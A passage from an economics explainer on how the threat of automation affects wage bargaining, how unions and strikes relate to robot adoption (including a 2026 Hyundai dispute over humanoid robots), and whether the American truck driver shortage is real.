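Alternatively, the firm may have to end the talks for good to get the machine. Until it does, a dispute costs each side what it did before the machine existed, so the starting point is still $30. But at $30 the firm keeps only $10, so it would rather leave and earn $16 with the machine. The worker has to come down to $24, where the firm gains nothing by leaving, but has no reason to go lower. The machine therefore affects pay only by limiting what the firm will agree to.

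In neither case does the firm buy the machine. The wage when the machine is a fallback is

w = o + b × (k − o)

where o is pay in the next-best job, k is the hourly cost of the machine, and b is the worker's share of whatever there is to divide (one half in the example). The table gives the wage for machines of different cost.

| Hourly cost of the machine | Wage if it is a fallback | Wage if it is only a limit |
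|---|---|---|
| No machine | $30 | $30 |
| $36 | $28 | $30 |
| $24 | $22 | $24 |
| $18 | Firm buys the machine | Firm buys the machine |

No firm would replace a worker earning the old wage with the $36 machine, because the machine costs more. It still lowers pay if the firm can fall back on it when wage talks fail. Pay falls furthest just before the machine becomes cheap enough to buy.

The fallback also weakens the link between pay and the value of the work. If customers pay more, so that the same hour of work brings in $50, the wage without a machine rises from $30 to $35. With the $24 machine as a fallback, the wage stays at $22, because the machine's output would also sell for more.

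If a firm lowers pay by threatening to automate but installs no machine, the worker still does the job and output is the same. The firm gains exactly the $8 an hour that the worker loses, so nothing is wasted, unlike in rent dissipation. This is the purest case of the transfer from workers to firms that critics of automation describe, and it will not appear in data on robot purchases.

### Pay in jobs that machines could do

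*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) tests whether the threat of automation lowers American workers' pay. It combines the Current Population Survey, a government household survey, with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's index of how easily computers could take over each occupation. Workers in more automatable occupations earned less. Arnoud attributes this to the threat, arguing that automation can affect many workers even if few firms adopt it.

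Experience also added less to pay in those occupations. A limit on what firms will pay would have this effect, since it would first hold down the pay of the highest earners, who tend to be the most experienced. But experience may also have lost value because computers had already made some skills less useful. The index rates what technology could do, not what employers had considered buying. Occupations that are easy to automate are also often easy to move abroad.

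Arnoud found a larger effect where more workers belonged to unions. This fits the bargaining example. If the workers' share is three quarters instead of one half, the $24 machine lowers their wage by $12, from $35 to $23. If their share is one quarter, the wage falls by $4, from $25 to $21.

Unions may also protect workers, if they can stop the firm from using the machine. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD working paper, found that relative wage growth in automatable occupations weakened as collective bargaining coverage declined. It estimates that if American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine occupations might have kept up with pay in low-wage ones through 2015. It also warns that such gains may increasingly reduce employment in those occupations. Unions may therefore raise pay in automatable jobs but leave workers with more pay to lose when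 a firm can credibly threaten to automate.

### Vacancies and the business cycle

In the 2010s American unemployment fell very low, but wages grew slowly. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, think that firms' option to automate is part of the explanation. In *Robots or Workers?* (2020), they built a model in which firms and workers spend time and money finding each other. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled job learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot. Otherwise it advertises the job, and if it finds someone, the two sides bargain over the wage.

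If the firm and the worker fail to agree, the firm still has the vacancy and may be able to automate it later. This fallback is weaker than the one in the example because the firm does not get the machine at once. Suppose the firm has only a one-in-four chance of getting the $24 machine if talks fail. The fallback is then worth $4 an hour on average instead of $16, and the wage is $28.

In Leduc and Liu's model, firms automate only jobs they have failed to fill, as employers say they do. The option to automate still lowers the pay of the people they hire, as critics argue. Leduc and Liu also tried a version in which firms automate jobs that people already hold, and it fitted the American data much worse.

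The threat grows in a boom, when automating is more profitable, so workers who are hard to replace win smaller raises than they normally would. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to quarterly figures for unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. In those data, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker varied about 40 times as much as real wages did. When they removed automation from the model, that multiple fell to about 9.

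The estimate shrank as Leduc and Liu revised the paper. In the 2020 draft, the ratio was more than 75% smaller without automation. In the 2023 version, it was 36% smaller, according to a summary of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. In the published article of that name, Leduc and Liu (2024) still call the channel quantitatively important.

The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell in the United States from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), Leduc and Liu calculated that it would have fallen only to about 59.5% if automation had stayed at its long-run average, which attributes half of the fall to automation. But that half includes the effect of robots that firms installed as well as the threat of automation. Other causes, such as weaker unions, outsourcing and contracts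 that stop employees from joining competitors, may explain the rest.

These figures measure how much better a model matches national statistics when it includes automation. They are not based on observed pay talks, and a different model might attribute more or less to automation. The 2023 version adds a comparison of 15 industries from 2001 to 2019. When computer equipment became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in industries with more automatable work. This supports another of the model's predictions, that firms open more posts when they know they can automate any they fail to fill, but it does not show that the threat of automation held down wages.

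According to National Affairs' *Real Work*, Basso and Rachedi compared American metropolitan areas with different levels of robot adoption and found that automation made inflation less sensitive to unemployment. They attribute this to the threat of automation keeping wages from rising when workers are scarce. But robots already installed could have the same effect by letting firms expand without competing for staff.

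### German manufacturers

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, measured employers' power more directly, using data on German manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2018. For each plant, Byambasuren estimated the revenue added by the last hour of work and divided it by the wage. This ratio, called the markdown, is 1 when workers receive everything the last hour adds. The average was 1.27, so workers received 79 cents of each euro the last hour added. At the median plant they received 89 cents. A similar estimate for American manufacturing is 65 cents on the dollar. The German figures depend on the method, and an earlier study of German manufacturers found no such power at the median firm.

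Byambasuren then asked whether robots increased the markdown. Only 7% of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, so the study measured exposure by district, using the growth in the German car industry's robots and each district's share of jobs in that industry. To remove the influence of conditions within Germany, Byambasuren predicted this growth from robot installations in six other European countries.

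On average, robot exposure had almost no effect on employers' power. The effect was clear only for workers doing routine tasks in East German districts where union coverage was below the national median. There, one more robot per thousand workers raised the markdown by 0.05. For a routine worker starting at the national average markdown, that would mean receiving about 3 cents less of each additional euro they generate. In districts with more union coverage, the effect on routine workers was about a tenth as large and statistically insignificant.

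East Germany has fewer large employers, and people there are reluctant to move west, so workers have poorer outside options. Most big car plants are in the west, so workers in the east are more likely to face the prospect of robots than robots already installed. The threat of automation should matter most under these conditions. But Byambasuren tested 12 combinations of region, union coverage and type of work. If robots had no effect anywhere and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be nearly half. The result held up in several checks, but in some others, including one that counted robots in every industry, it was not significant under the stricter of two statistical tests.

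The effect of the threat is also hard to separate from the effect of actual robots. Byambasuren controlled for robots that plants had installed, but had data on them only for 2014 to 2018. In those years, the effect in the low-union eastern districts was close to zero with or without the control, so this check cannot distinguish the threat from installed robots.

Wages barely changed even where the markdown rose, so employers probably gained by holding back raises as the value of the work grew, as Leduc and Liu would expect. But routine employment also fell at eastern plants in low-union districts. With fewer people doing the work, each remaining worker may have added more to revenue, which would raise the markdown even without a threat of automation.

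### Monopsony power can encourage or discourage automation

The employer with monopsony power in the opening section had ten workers at $20 an hour and could attract an eleventh only by raising everyone's pay to $20.50. Whether that power makes automation more likely depends on how the employer sets pay:

| How the employer sets pay | Cost of an eleventh worker | Buys a $24 machine instead? |
|---|---|---|
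| One wage for everyone | $25.50 | Yes |
| A separate deal with each worker | $20.50 | No |
| One wage, with a legal minimum of $20.50 | $20.50 | No |
| Competing employers push the wage to $26 | $26.00 | Yes |

An employer who negotiates separately with each worker can hire more people cheaply and has little use for machines until competitors push wages up. Mississippi planters behaved much like this when they put off mechanizing until the 1927 flood weakened their hold on black workers.

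An employer who pays everyone the same wage has the opposite incentive, and may even want to replace people it already has. If a machine replaces the tenth worker, the employer needs to attract only nine people and can pay them $19.50 an hour. The hourly wage bill falls from $200 to $175.50, so the $24 machine pays for itself although the worker cost only $20. Of the $24.50 saved, $4.50 comes from lower pay for the nine who stay. Employers seldom cut wages openly, but they could get the same result by giving smaller raises.

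Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, model firms that each pay a single wage. They find that monopsony power leads firms to automate more until they run out of tasks that machines can do. They also point out that a minimum wage can reduce automation, as in the third row of the table. In Acemoglu's example, where employers had no monopsony power, a minimum wage increased automation.

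To test the model, Azar and colleagues compared 722 American local labor markets between 1990 and 2015. On average, one more robot per thousand workers lowered employment by about 2% and hourly wages by slightly more. They measured how concentrated employment was in 1990 with an index that is higher when a few employers account for most of the jobs in an industry. The effect of robots was about 60% larger on employment and 35% larger on hourly wages in an area at the 75th percentile of concentration than in one at the 25th. The more concentrated area is roughly equivalent to one with two equal-sized employers in each industry, and the less concentrated area to one with four or five.

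This pattern does not prove that powerful employers bought more robots, because Azar and colleagues had no count of robots by area. They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and from robot growth in Europe. Robots may instead have done more harm in concentrated areas because workers who lost a job there had fewer places to apply. Consistent with that explanation, robots raised unemployment by about the same amount everywhere, but in concentrated areas more people stopped looking for work.

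### Other effects on firms that do not automate

Pay can also fall at firms without machines because their competitors have them. A firm that automates can lower its prices and take customers from other firms, which then need fewer workers. Mileni Munari (2025), in *Beyond Skills*, studied French manufacturing from 2003 to 2019 and estimated that automation raised the pay of high-skill workers at automating firms by 7% compared with similar workers at other firms. The gain was 5% for low-skill workers, whose tasks the machines took over. Because these gains are relative, they could reflect pay losses at the firms that did not automate.

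Competition should reduce sales and jobs as well as pay at firms without machines, whereas the threat of automation should reduce only pay. In Leduc and Liu's model, the threat also leads firms to create more jobs. A study that followed only wages could not distinguish the two explanations.

The threat of automation can even raise pay by driving workers away. Byambasuren cites research by Cavounidis and colleagues on American teamsters (drivers of horse-drawn wagons) in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were arriving. Young people avoided the occupation because they expected it to disappear, and employers had to pay more to those who did enter. The prospect of automation made labor scarcer before trucks had replaced many teamsters.

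### AI and pay demands

There is little evidence that AI has affected pay demands, and most of it is indirect. The clearest cases are negotiations over a specific automation plan, such as those at Hyundai, but nobody knows how much more the union there would have asked for without the robots.

*Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, finds that AI exposure is higher in well-paid jobs that require more education. Arnoud and Byambasuren looked mainly at routine work, so their results may not carry over to workers in these jobs, who may have more rents to lose. Equitable Growth also finds that AI has slightly raised incomes overall, though the effect depends on whether workplaces use it to assist workers or to automate their jobs. This does not rule out a threat effect, because incomes can rise even when employers take most of the gain, as when a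 worker's output rises from $40 to $50 but the wage rises by only $1.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers what would happen if many firms automated at once. Displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs and pull wages down, which would reduce the saving from automating and slow automation. In the extreme case, wages would fall close to the cost of the AI, even for people who kept their jobs. In the bargaining example, the worker could always fall back on a $20 job, but a technology that can do many kinds of work could lower pay in that job too. This is a theoretical result, and the paper does not estimate how close any labor market is to it.

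Workers may also respond to a threat by organizing. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation*, asked almost 4,300 American workers how likely they were to lose a job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. Those who were more afraid were more likely to say they intended to join a union. The survey did not track whether they joined or what they later asked for. In Denmark, by contrast, Munch and Olney found that the threat of moving work abroad reduced union membership.

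## Do unions and strikes speed automation up or slow it down?

Unions and strikes may speed automation up, because high wages and stoppages give managers a reason to replace people with machines. They may also slow it down, because managers may hold back from buying equipment if they expect the union to claim part of the return. There is some evidence for both effects, and much seems to depend on the kind of machine and on which decisions workers' representatives have a say in.

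### The self-acting mule

In the 1820s, British cotton spinners worked the mule, a machine that drew out and twisted hundreds of threads at once. Power drove part of each cycle, but the spinner still had to push the carriage back by hand and guide the yarn evenly onto the spindles. This took skill, and the spinners had strong unions. During a strike in the mid-1820s, mill owners from towns near Manchester asked the engineer Richard Roberts to design a mule that would do these steps itself. Roberts patented a "self-acting" mule in 1825 and an improved version in 1830.

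Andrew Ure, a champion of the factory system, wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that the self-acting spinning mule showed that "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". The mule is one of three cases from British textiles in Tine Bruland's *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* (1982), which argued that strikes influenced which problems inventors worked on. Employers learned from a strike which operation allowed a few workers to stop a whole mill, and they asked engineers to mechanize it.

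Mill owners could have made the same request just to cut costs. Spinners were among the best-paid workers in the mills, so even an owner who had never faced a strike might have wanted a mule that did not need them.

In *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979), William Lazonick found that the men who minded the new mules kept much of the spinners' power, contrary to Ure's prediction. Someone still had to adjust the machine and direct the assistants who joined broken threads. Owners mostly left this to the same kind of worker, which spared them from supervising the assistants. The minders' unions later negotiated detailed lists of piece rates. Owners may have bought the mule to escape the spinners, but they still had to bargain with the workers who ran it.

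### Numerically controlled machine tools

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) makes the best-known modern case that control over workers is a motive for automation. It examines the choice between record-playback, in which a machine repeated a machinist's movements, and numerical control, in which programmers wrote the instructions. Noble argued that managers, engineers and the Air Force favored numerical control partly because it took decisions away from machinists, and that they dropped record-playback before finding out how well it would work in ordinary machine shops.

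Noble also reported that the new machines ran badly without skilled and willing operators. At its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, General Electric let a group of operators organize their own work in a trial that began in the late 1960s. Noble wrote that management ended the trial in the 1970s because it did not want to give up authority over the shop floor.

Noble's critics reply that numerical control was better for demanding work. Record-playback could repeat only what a machinist could cut by hand, while a programmer could calculate a more complicated shape and change it later without making a new part. Other researchers questioned whether numerical control weakened machinists. Paul Adler and Bryan Borys reviewed the research in 1989 and concluded that the technology tended to raise the skill that jobs required. Maryellen Kelley surveyed American metalworking plants and found many in which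 machinists wrote programs themselves. These findings are evidence against the idea that numerical control had to deskill workers, but weaker evidence about what managers hoped for when they bought it.

### What do bosses do?

Stephen Marglin's *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) raised the same issue about factories in general. It argued that employers divided work into small tasks, and later gathered workers under one roof, to secure their own role and control the work, and that neither step was necessary to get more output from the same resources. In Adam Smith's pin factory, each worker does one operation and loses no time switching tasks. Marglin answered that a single pin maker could save nearly as much time by drawing wire for several days, then cutting it for several days, and so on. In Marglin's account, employers divided the work anyway because a worker who knew the whole trade could make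 and sell pins without them.

Marglin's argument depends on what counts as efficient. Suppose a weaver at home works 50 hours a week and makes 50 yards of cloth. Under factory discipline the same weaver works 65 hours, makes 65 yards and earns the same weekly pay. The employer's labor cost per yard falls by 23%, although output per hour is unchanged.

David Landes replied in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) that dividing the work did save money, because an employer could hire cheaper workers for the easy steps instead of paying a skilled person to do every step. He also argued that factories generally displaced work at home only once powered machines gave them lower costs. If discipline had been enough to make factories profitable, they should have spread sooner.

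The two sides disagree about whether higher output or greater control over workers was decisive, and a single machine can provide both. A power loom, for example, can weave more cloth per hour and also let the owner set the pace of work. It is therefore unclear from the history whether firms generally automate more when workers have more bargaining power.

### Two opposite predictions

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, list Marglin among the economists who see new technology as a possible means of eroding workers' bargaining power. By that reasoning, hostile labor relations should lead to more automation. A more conventional view in economics predicts less automation because of the hold-up problem, which Paul Grout formalized in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984). A firm has to buy equipment before workers can use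 it. Workers can then ask for a share of what the equipment earns, and the firm cannot easily refuse if the equipment is worth little elsewhere. A firm that expects this will buy less equipment.

In the earlier bargaining example, a worker who brought in $40 an hour and could get $20 elsewhere earned $30 before a machine became available. Suppose the $40 is what remains of $50 in revenue after the firm spends $10 an hour on equipment. If the firm could resell the equipment at full price when talks fail, the wage is still $30. If the equipment has no resale value, the firm loses the $10 whether or not talks succeed, so the two sides split $30 equally instead of $20, and the wage is $35.

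The general formula, which adds next-best pay to one that Presidente (2022) uses in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, is

w = o + b × (R − (1 − s) × K − o)

where o and b are again next-best pay and the worker's share, R is revenue, K is the cost of the equipment and s is the share of that cost the firm loses if talks fail. Economists call the lost part a sunk cost.

The firm in this example has two options. It can buy a better tool that costs another $4 an hour and adds $6 an hour to revenue, or it can build a robot line that does the whole job without workers for $43 an hour.

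| What the firm keeps per hour | Equipment can be resold | Equipment is worthless elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with existing equipment | $10 | $5 |
| Worker with the better tool | $11 | $4 |
| Robot line | $7 | $7 |

In the first column, the firm buys the tool and keeps the worker. In the second, the tool would earn $2 more than it costs, but the worker's pay would rise by $3, so the firm builds the robot line instead. The line uses $43 of resources an hour to do what a worker and equipment could do for $30, so society loses $13 an hour.

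Strong unions can therefore lead firms to invest less in equipment that workers use and more in equipment that replaces them. If a contract fixed the wage at $30 in advance, the firm would buy the tool and keep $12. But workers would gain by reopening the contract once the firm had paid for the tool, so this works only if the contract is enforceable.

The prediction about robots assumes that workers cannot hold up a robot line too. Presidente argues that they cannot, because robots are general-purpose machines with a second-hand market and many firms rent them. But as noted earlier, fitting a robot into a factory can cost up to four times as much as the robot itself, and a firm cannot resell that work. The technicians who maintain the line might therefore have strong bargaining power, as the men who ran the spinning mules did.

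### Evidence from countries and industries

Presidente tested both predictions on 35 countries and 18 industries from 1993 to 2015. Presidente measured each industry's sunk costs by how little second-hand equipment American firms in it bought in 1994, since firms seldom buy used equipment that was built for one purpose. By this measure, sunk costs were highest in car making and chemicals and lowest in construction. Presidente then tested whether strong labor institutions were associated with more robots especially in industries with high sunk costs. This comparison controls for anything that affects all industries in a country equally, such as generous unemployment benefits.

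The table compares a country at the top of each scale with one at the bottom. It shows how much larger the difference between them was in an industry with sunk costs one standard deviation above average than in an industry with average sunk costs.

| Strength of labor, measured by | Robots installed a year per thousand workers | Total investment per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Employee representation | +0.40 | About a quarter lower |
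| Share of workers covered by union contracts | +0.27 | No clear difference |
| Labor rights in the constitution | +0.23 | About a quarter lower |
| Share of workers in unions | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These effects are large compared with the 0.47 robots a year per thousand workers that the average industry installed. But only the result for employee representation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while the results for union contracts and constitutional rights are significant only at the 10% level. The figures also compare extremes, so a realistic change in a country's laws would have a smaller effect. Presidente notes that industry-level data cannot establish that hold-up caused the difference.

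Unions might also welcome robots when demand is high and workers are scarce, which would produce the same pattern even if hold-up played no role. Presidente checked this by adjusting for growth in each country's trading partners, and the results barely changed.

The 2020 version of *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* compares 53 countries. It finds that labor institutions explained 10% to 34% of the differences in robot adoption from 1995 to 2013, depending on the measure, somewhat less than aging did. A country with the strongest employee representation added about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers over the period than a country with none. The average country had 0.45 robots per thousand workers in 2013. For a more typical gap in representation between countries (one standard deviation), the same estimate implies about 0.2 more robots per thousand workers.

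The relationship between union coverage and robot use does not hold in every country. Union contracts cover almost all workers in France and fewer than 20% in Japan, but both countries had roughly 100 robots per thousand workers in their car industries.

### Strikes

In the 2020 version, Presidente also examined strikes, using International Labour Organization records for the early 1990s that cover five broad sectors: agriculture, mining, utilities, construction and manufacturing. If strikes make employers want robots, the sectors with more strikes should respond more when robots become cheaper. Few countries publish robot prices, so Presidente used the price of American semiconductors instead.

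Between 1995 and 2013, a 10% fall in that price went with 23 more robots a year in sectors where the number of workers on strike had been one standard deviation above average. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the figure was about 60 robots, or 14% of average yearly installations. Measuring strike activity by the number of strikes or the total days lost gave similar results, but measuring it by days lost per worker showed no effect.

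Presidente suspects that the employment figures used to calculate days lost per worker are unreliable. But the size of a country's manufacturing sector could also explain the pattern, because the strike measures that show a link are all totals, and so is the number of robots. A country with a very large manufacturing sector will have many strikers and buy many robots when prices fall, even if its workers strike no more often than workers elsewhere. Presidente's controls only partly account for size, so the result is weak evidence that employers automate in response to strikes.

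### Representation inside the workplace

Belloc and colleagues used a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 workplaces across the European Union. About a quarter of the workplaces had a body that represented employees, such as a union or a works council, and 7% used robots. Within the same country and industry, workplaces with representation were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots. Much of this gap exists because those workplaces tend to be larger. Adjusting for size, age and other characteristics reduced it to 1.4 points. The same adjustment reduced the gap for software that analyzes data from 15 points to 3.8.

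Past strikes did not explain these gaps. Workplaces with strikes or similar action in the previous three years were 2.1 points more likely to use robots, but the margin of error runs from about 3 points less to 7 points more. The survey therefore does not show that strikes lead to robot use, but it cannot rule out a substantial effect.

Representation made the most difference to technology use where managers said representatives had real influence. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely these workplaces were to use each technology than workplaces without representation.

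| Representatives' influence over | Robots: little influence | Robots: more influence | Data software: little influence | Data software: more influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Working time | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| How work is organized | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Layoffs | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

Belloc and colleagues conclude that worker representation mainly makes new technology easier to introduce. Workers who trust the firm to retrain them have less reason to hide what they know about the job, and a representative can negotiate new shifts for everyone at once. But well-managed firms may be more likely both to consult their staff and to buy new equipment, which would produce the same correlation even if consultation had no effect.

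Evidence from Italy comes closer to showing cause and effect, because workers there have the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that size should otherwise be similar, so a jump in technology use at the threshold would probably come from representation. Representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no detectable effect on robots. It did not change employment, but it increased training. These results apply to small firms, which are very different from the car plants where most robots are used.

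In Germany, by contrast, establishments with works councils used less digital technology, according to research by Genz and co-authors cited by Belloc and colleagues. Employees can elect a works council at establishments with at least five permanent staff, and the council can block technology that monitors their behavior or performance. Managers at establishments with councils rated their equipment about 0.3 points lower on a ten-point scale. Where many employees did physically demanding work, the relationship reversed. Works councils seem to have resisted technology that could monitor workers or take their jobs, and to have supported machines that reduced physical strain.

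A rating is a weak measure because managers were comparing their firms with others in their industry and may have had different firms in mind. *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils* (Stettes) used a 2022 survey to count the digital technologies that German companies used, and found no significant difference between companies with and without worker representation.

### Unions and routine jobs in Norway

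Unions can also encourage automation through their effect on wages, without any strike or dispute over new equipment. *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change* (Kostøl and Svarstad, 2023) studies all Norwegian workplaces from 2000 to 2014. Unions may recruit more easily at workplaces that are already changing, so the paper uses changes in how union members were taxed, which altered the incentive to join for reasons unrelated to any workplace's technology.

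Where union membership rose, pay rose for workers in routine jobs, the ones most exposed to automation, relative to others. Employers then wanted fewer routine workers relative to others. Fafo's summary, *Trade unions contribute to technological change in the workplace*, describes this as unions accelerating technological change by narrowing pay gaps. The evidence for this is the mix of jobs, though, and employers could also cut routine jobs by outsourcing them.

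Kostøl and Svarstad also found that unions influenced the demand for routine workers at any given level of relative pay. They read this as support for theories in which unions bargain over jobs as well as wages, so that a firm employs more people than it would choose to at the agreed wage. A union can therefore encourage automation by raising routine workers' pay, while also limiting how many of their jobs the firm can cut in response.

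### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they look at different machines. Workers can hold up a firm only if the equipment needs them. Belloc and colleagues report that several older studies of ordinary equipment found that unions reduced investment, particularly where sunk costs were high, while others found no sign of hold-up. Presidente's results fit the theory better, because robots increased and total investment fell in the same industries. Data software usually needs people who understand the work, so it makes sense that firms use more of it where worker representatives have a say over training.

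The studies also measure different kinds of power. Presidente's indexes reflect national laws and contracts that can cover a whole industry, and these raise wages at many firms at once. Belloc and colleagues compared workplaces within the same country and industry, which removes most of that effect. They found the link between representation and robots only where negotiations above the workplace mostly set wages, so local representatives had little influence on pay. Their figures therefore mainly reflect the effect of cooperation. National bargaining may give employers a reason to automate, while a works council may make automation easier to carry out.

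Robots can also affect unions, which makes any comparison harder to interpret. Anelli and co-authors studied 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. Membership fell because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones, while membership within industries showed no clear decline. A researcher who looks at a region after the robots have arrived could find many robots and few union members and wrongly conclude that unions discourage robots.

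Unions may affect what happens to workers after a firm automates more than whether it automates. Presidente cites Dauth and colleagues' finding that robots displaced fewer workers in German areas with more union members. Presidente considers this hard to reconcile with hold-up and suggests that German labor relations are unusual.

### Hyundai and its union

South Korea has a rapidly aging workforce and strong unions at its largest manufacturers, although only about one Korean worker in eight belongs to a union. It is also one of the heaviest users of robots. In 2013 its electronics industry had almost 80 robots per thousand workers, while most other rich countries had 15 or fewer, according to Presidente. Aging and union power could each explain this, so the national figures cannot separate their effects.

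The dispute at Hyundai Motor shows pressure both for and against automation within one company. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) reports that the company's plan to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, had pushed its shares to record highs by January 2026. That month the union told members that no robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between labor and management. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) quotes the union as saying the robots were "aimed at cutting labor costs".

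Negotiations began in May. Besides job guarantees, the union wanted fixed salaries instead of hourly wages and a retirement age of 65 instead of 60, according to humanoid.guide's *Hyundai Atlas strike puts humanoid deployment into labor talks*. A fixed salary would protect pay if robots reduced workers' hours. A company automating only because it lacked workers should be glad to keep experienced people for another five years. It might still refuse if pay rises with seniority, as it often does in Korea, because its oldest workers would cost the most. Its problem would then be expensive labor rather than a shortage of people willing to work.

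In mid-July, after the strike vote described earlier, workers began walking out for part of their shifts. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, reported that the union opposed the plan to put Atlas on the production line. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), however, Hyundai said that the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that Atlas would arrive first at a US plant in 2028. Both accounts could be accurate, since a union that expects robots in a few years has reason to secure pay and job guarantees while the company still depends on its members.

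On August 21, a strike by 39,000 employees stopped production at three Korean plants. The two sides reached an agreement after 110 days, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots*.

Hyundai has continued to prepare for the robots, and in September it opened a center in Georgia to train and test Atlas. It plans to use about 25,000 of the robots at Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide over the next few years (Lee 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). The Korean union does not represent workers at the Georgia plant. A union that can refuse robots may therefore give a company more reason to want them, but also lead it to install them elsewhere first.

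Hyundai also has a reason to use Atlas that has little to do with its own workers. In October it created a team to oversee its robotics strategy and sped up plans to mass-produce and sell Atlas (Tsai 2026, *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production*). Showing that the robot works in Hyundai's own factories would help the company sell it to other manufacturers.

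## Is there a shortage of truck drivers?

American trucking firms began reporting a driver shortage soon after Congress deregulated their industry in 1980, but economists dispute the claim. If the shortage is real and lasting, driverless trucks would mostly haul freight that has no available driver. But if firms could find drivers by paying more, the trucks would mostly replace people who would do the job for a better wage.

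### How the industry forecasts a shortage

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade organization, has sponsored studies of the shortage since at least 1987. In 2019 it forecast that carriers would lack 160,000 drivers by 2028, and it later moved the date to 2030. The ATA attributes the shortage largely to demographics. Drivers are getting older, there are fewer of the young white men whom carriers have traditionally hired, and carriers have attracted few people from other groups. As a remedy, the ATA wants the government to let teenagers drive trucks between states.

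The ATA does not routinely explain its method, but Burks and colleagues pieced much of it together, mainly from a report that the consulting firm Global Insight wrote for the association in 2005. The forecasters first estimate how many drivers carriers will need, based on the expected growth of the industry. They then estimate how many drivers there will be by taking the share of each demographic group that drives trucks and applying it to the group's expected size. The figures below are invented to show how this works:

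| Group | Workers in ten years | Share who drive trucks | Drivers | Drivers if each share rises by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men | 27 million | 4% | 1,080,000 | 1,188,000 |
| Younger men | 20 million | 2% | 400,000 | 440,000 |
| Women | 65 million | 0.2% | 130,000 | 143,000 |
| Total | 112 million | | 1,610,000 | 1,771,000 |

If carriers need 1,770,000 drivers, the forecast is a shortage of 160,000. The shortage disappears if 4.4% of older men drive trucks instead of 4%, and other groups' shares rise in proportion. Higher pay might well raise the shares that much, but the method leaves out the effect of pay. In one of its two scenarios, Global Insight simply extended the trend in each group's share since 1994 in a straight line.

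Burks and colleagues accept the exercise in principle but object to treating the result as a prediction of unfilled jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does something similar for every occupation every two years, without declaring a long-term shortage in any of them. Burks and colleagues also point out that most blue-collar occupations have an aging workforce, so aging does not explain why trucking in particular should run out of people.

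### The forecast for 2014

Global Insight's report projected that carriers would be 111,000 drivers short by 2014 "in the absence of substantial market adjustments". Demand for freight rose sharply that year, and carriers did complain of a shortage. Truckload carriers, which haul full trailers point to point for other companies, then raised pay. More people from groups that had supplied few drivers became truckers, and these carriers did well financially. By 2016 the trade press was describing a sluggish market.

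Burks and colleagues also report that in long-distance general freight as a whole, hourly pay rose by 11% after inflation between September 2009 and February 2016, from $23.17 to $25.75 in 2022 dollars. Employment rose by 15.7% from its low in April 2010, to 674,000. The figures cover all non-managerial staff, including some who do not drive. They also start in a deep recession, when many people would have taken a driving job without a raise, so higher pay can't account for all of the new workers.

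The forecast was conditional, so the outcome does not prove it wrong. But the ATA's own consultants had identified pay as part of the problem. They wrote that drivers' weekly earnings had fallen relative to construction workers' in the early 2000s, and that carriers would have to reverse that decline and then raise drivers' relative pay further.

### Can higher pay bring in drivers?

Economists accept that carriers can run short of drivers for a few months, but they doubt that a shortage could last for decades. Lasting shortages usually occur when the law caps pay or when training is long or expensive. No law caps drivers' pay, and most courses for the license that tractor-trailer drivers need take six or seven weeks, compared with years for a nurse. A Minnesota community college charged $6,000 for such a course in 2022.

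People also seem to move in and out of the job much as they do in other occupations. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the evidence in *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024). The review cites a 2019 study in which Burks and Kristen Monaco found that about 82% of drivers at for-hire carriers were still truck drivers a year later, a normal rate for American workers. People were more likely to become and remain drivers when the pay and hours compared well with those in jobs requiring similar skills. Jonathan Phares and Andrew Balthrop found in 2022 that entry into truck driving responded more strongly to wages than entry into comparable occupations did.

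Burks and Monaco found that drivers had lower unemployment than workers in some similar occupations. This is evidence of a tight market, but not necessarily of a shortage.

### Two tests of a lasting shortage

The best evidence of a shortage would be a large rise in unfilled jobs, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish vacancies by occupation. Economists have therefore relied on two indirect tests, both from 1950s studies.

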